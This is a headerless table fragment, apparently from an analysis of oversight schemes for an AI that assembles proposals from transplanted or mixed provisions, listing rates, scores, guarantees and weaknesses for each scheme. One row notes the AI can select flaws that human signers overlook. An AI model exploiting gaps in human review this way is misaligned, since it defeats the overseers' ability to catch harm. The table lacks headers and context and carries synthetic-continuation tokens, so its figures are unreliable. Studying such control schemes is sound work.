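|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transplant | 17% | About 2.3 | The host author's checks on 171 of 190 pairs | Repeated changes can reach any mixture |
| Mixtures hold 1% of the base, with *q* at 10% | 0.8% | 6.88, but the AI picks a mixture at most 10% of the time | A limit of *e*/*q* on the chance of a mixture | The limit is empty once *q* is 1% or less |
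| Experts check every new pair | 0%, or 16% if they miss one clash in ten | About 6.7 | Protection from clashes between two provisions | Harm can need more provisions or outside events |
| Blocks of five provisions | 74% | 3.08 | Bargains and checks within each block | Blocks can still clash, and authors can misuse them |
| People adopt each mixture | 31% if signers miss one flawed mixture in ten | Up to 6.88 | Human responsibility for the whole package | The AI can select flaws that signers overlook |
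| Thirty whole proposals | 0% | 2.04 | The original guarantee | Careless authors and near-copies weaken the pool |
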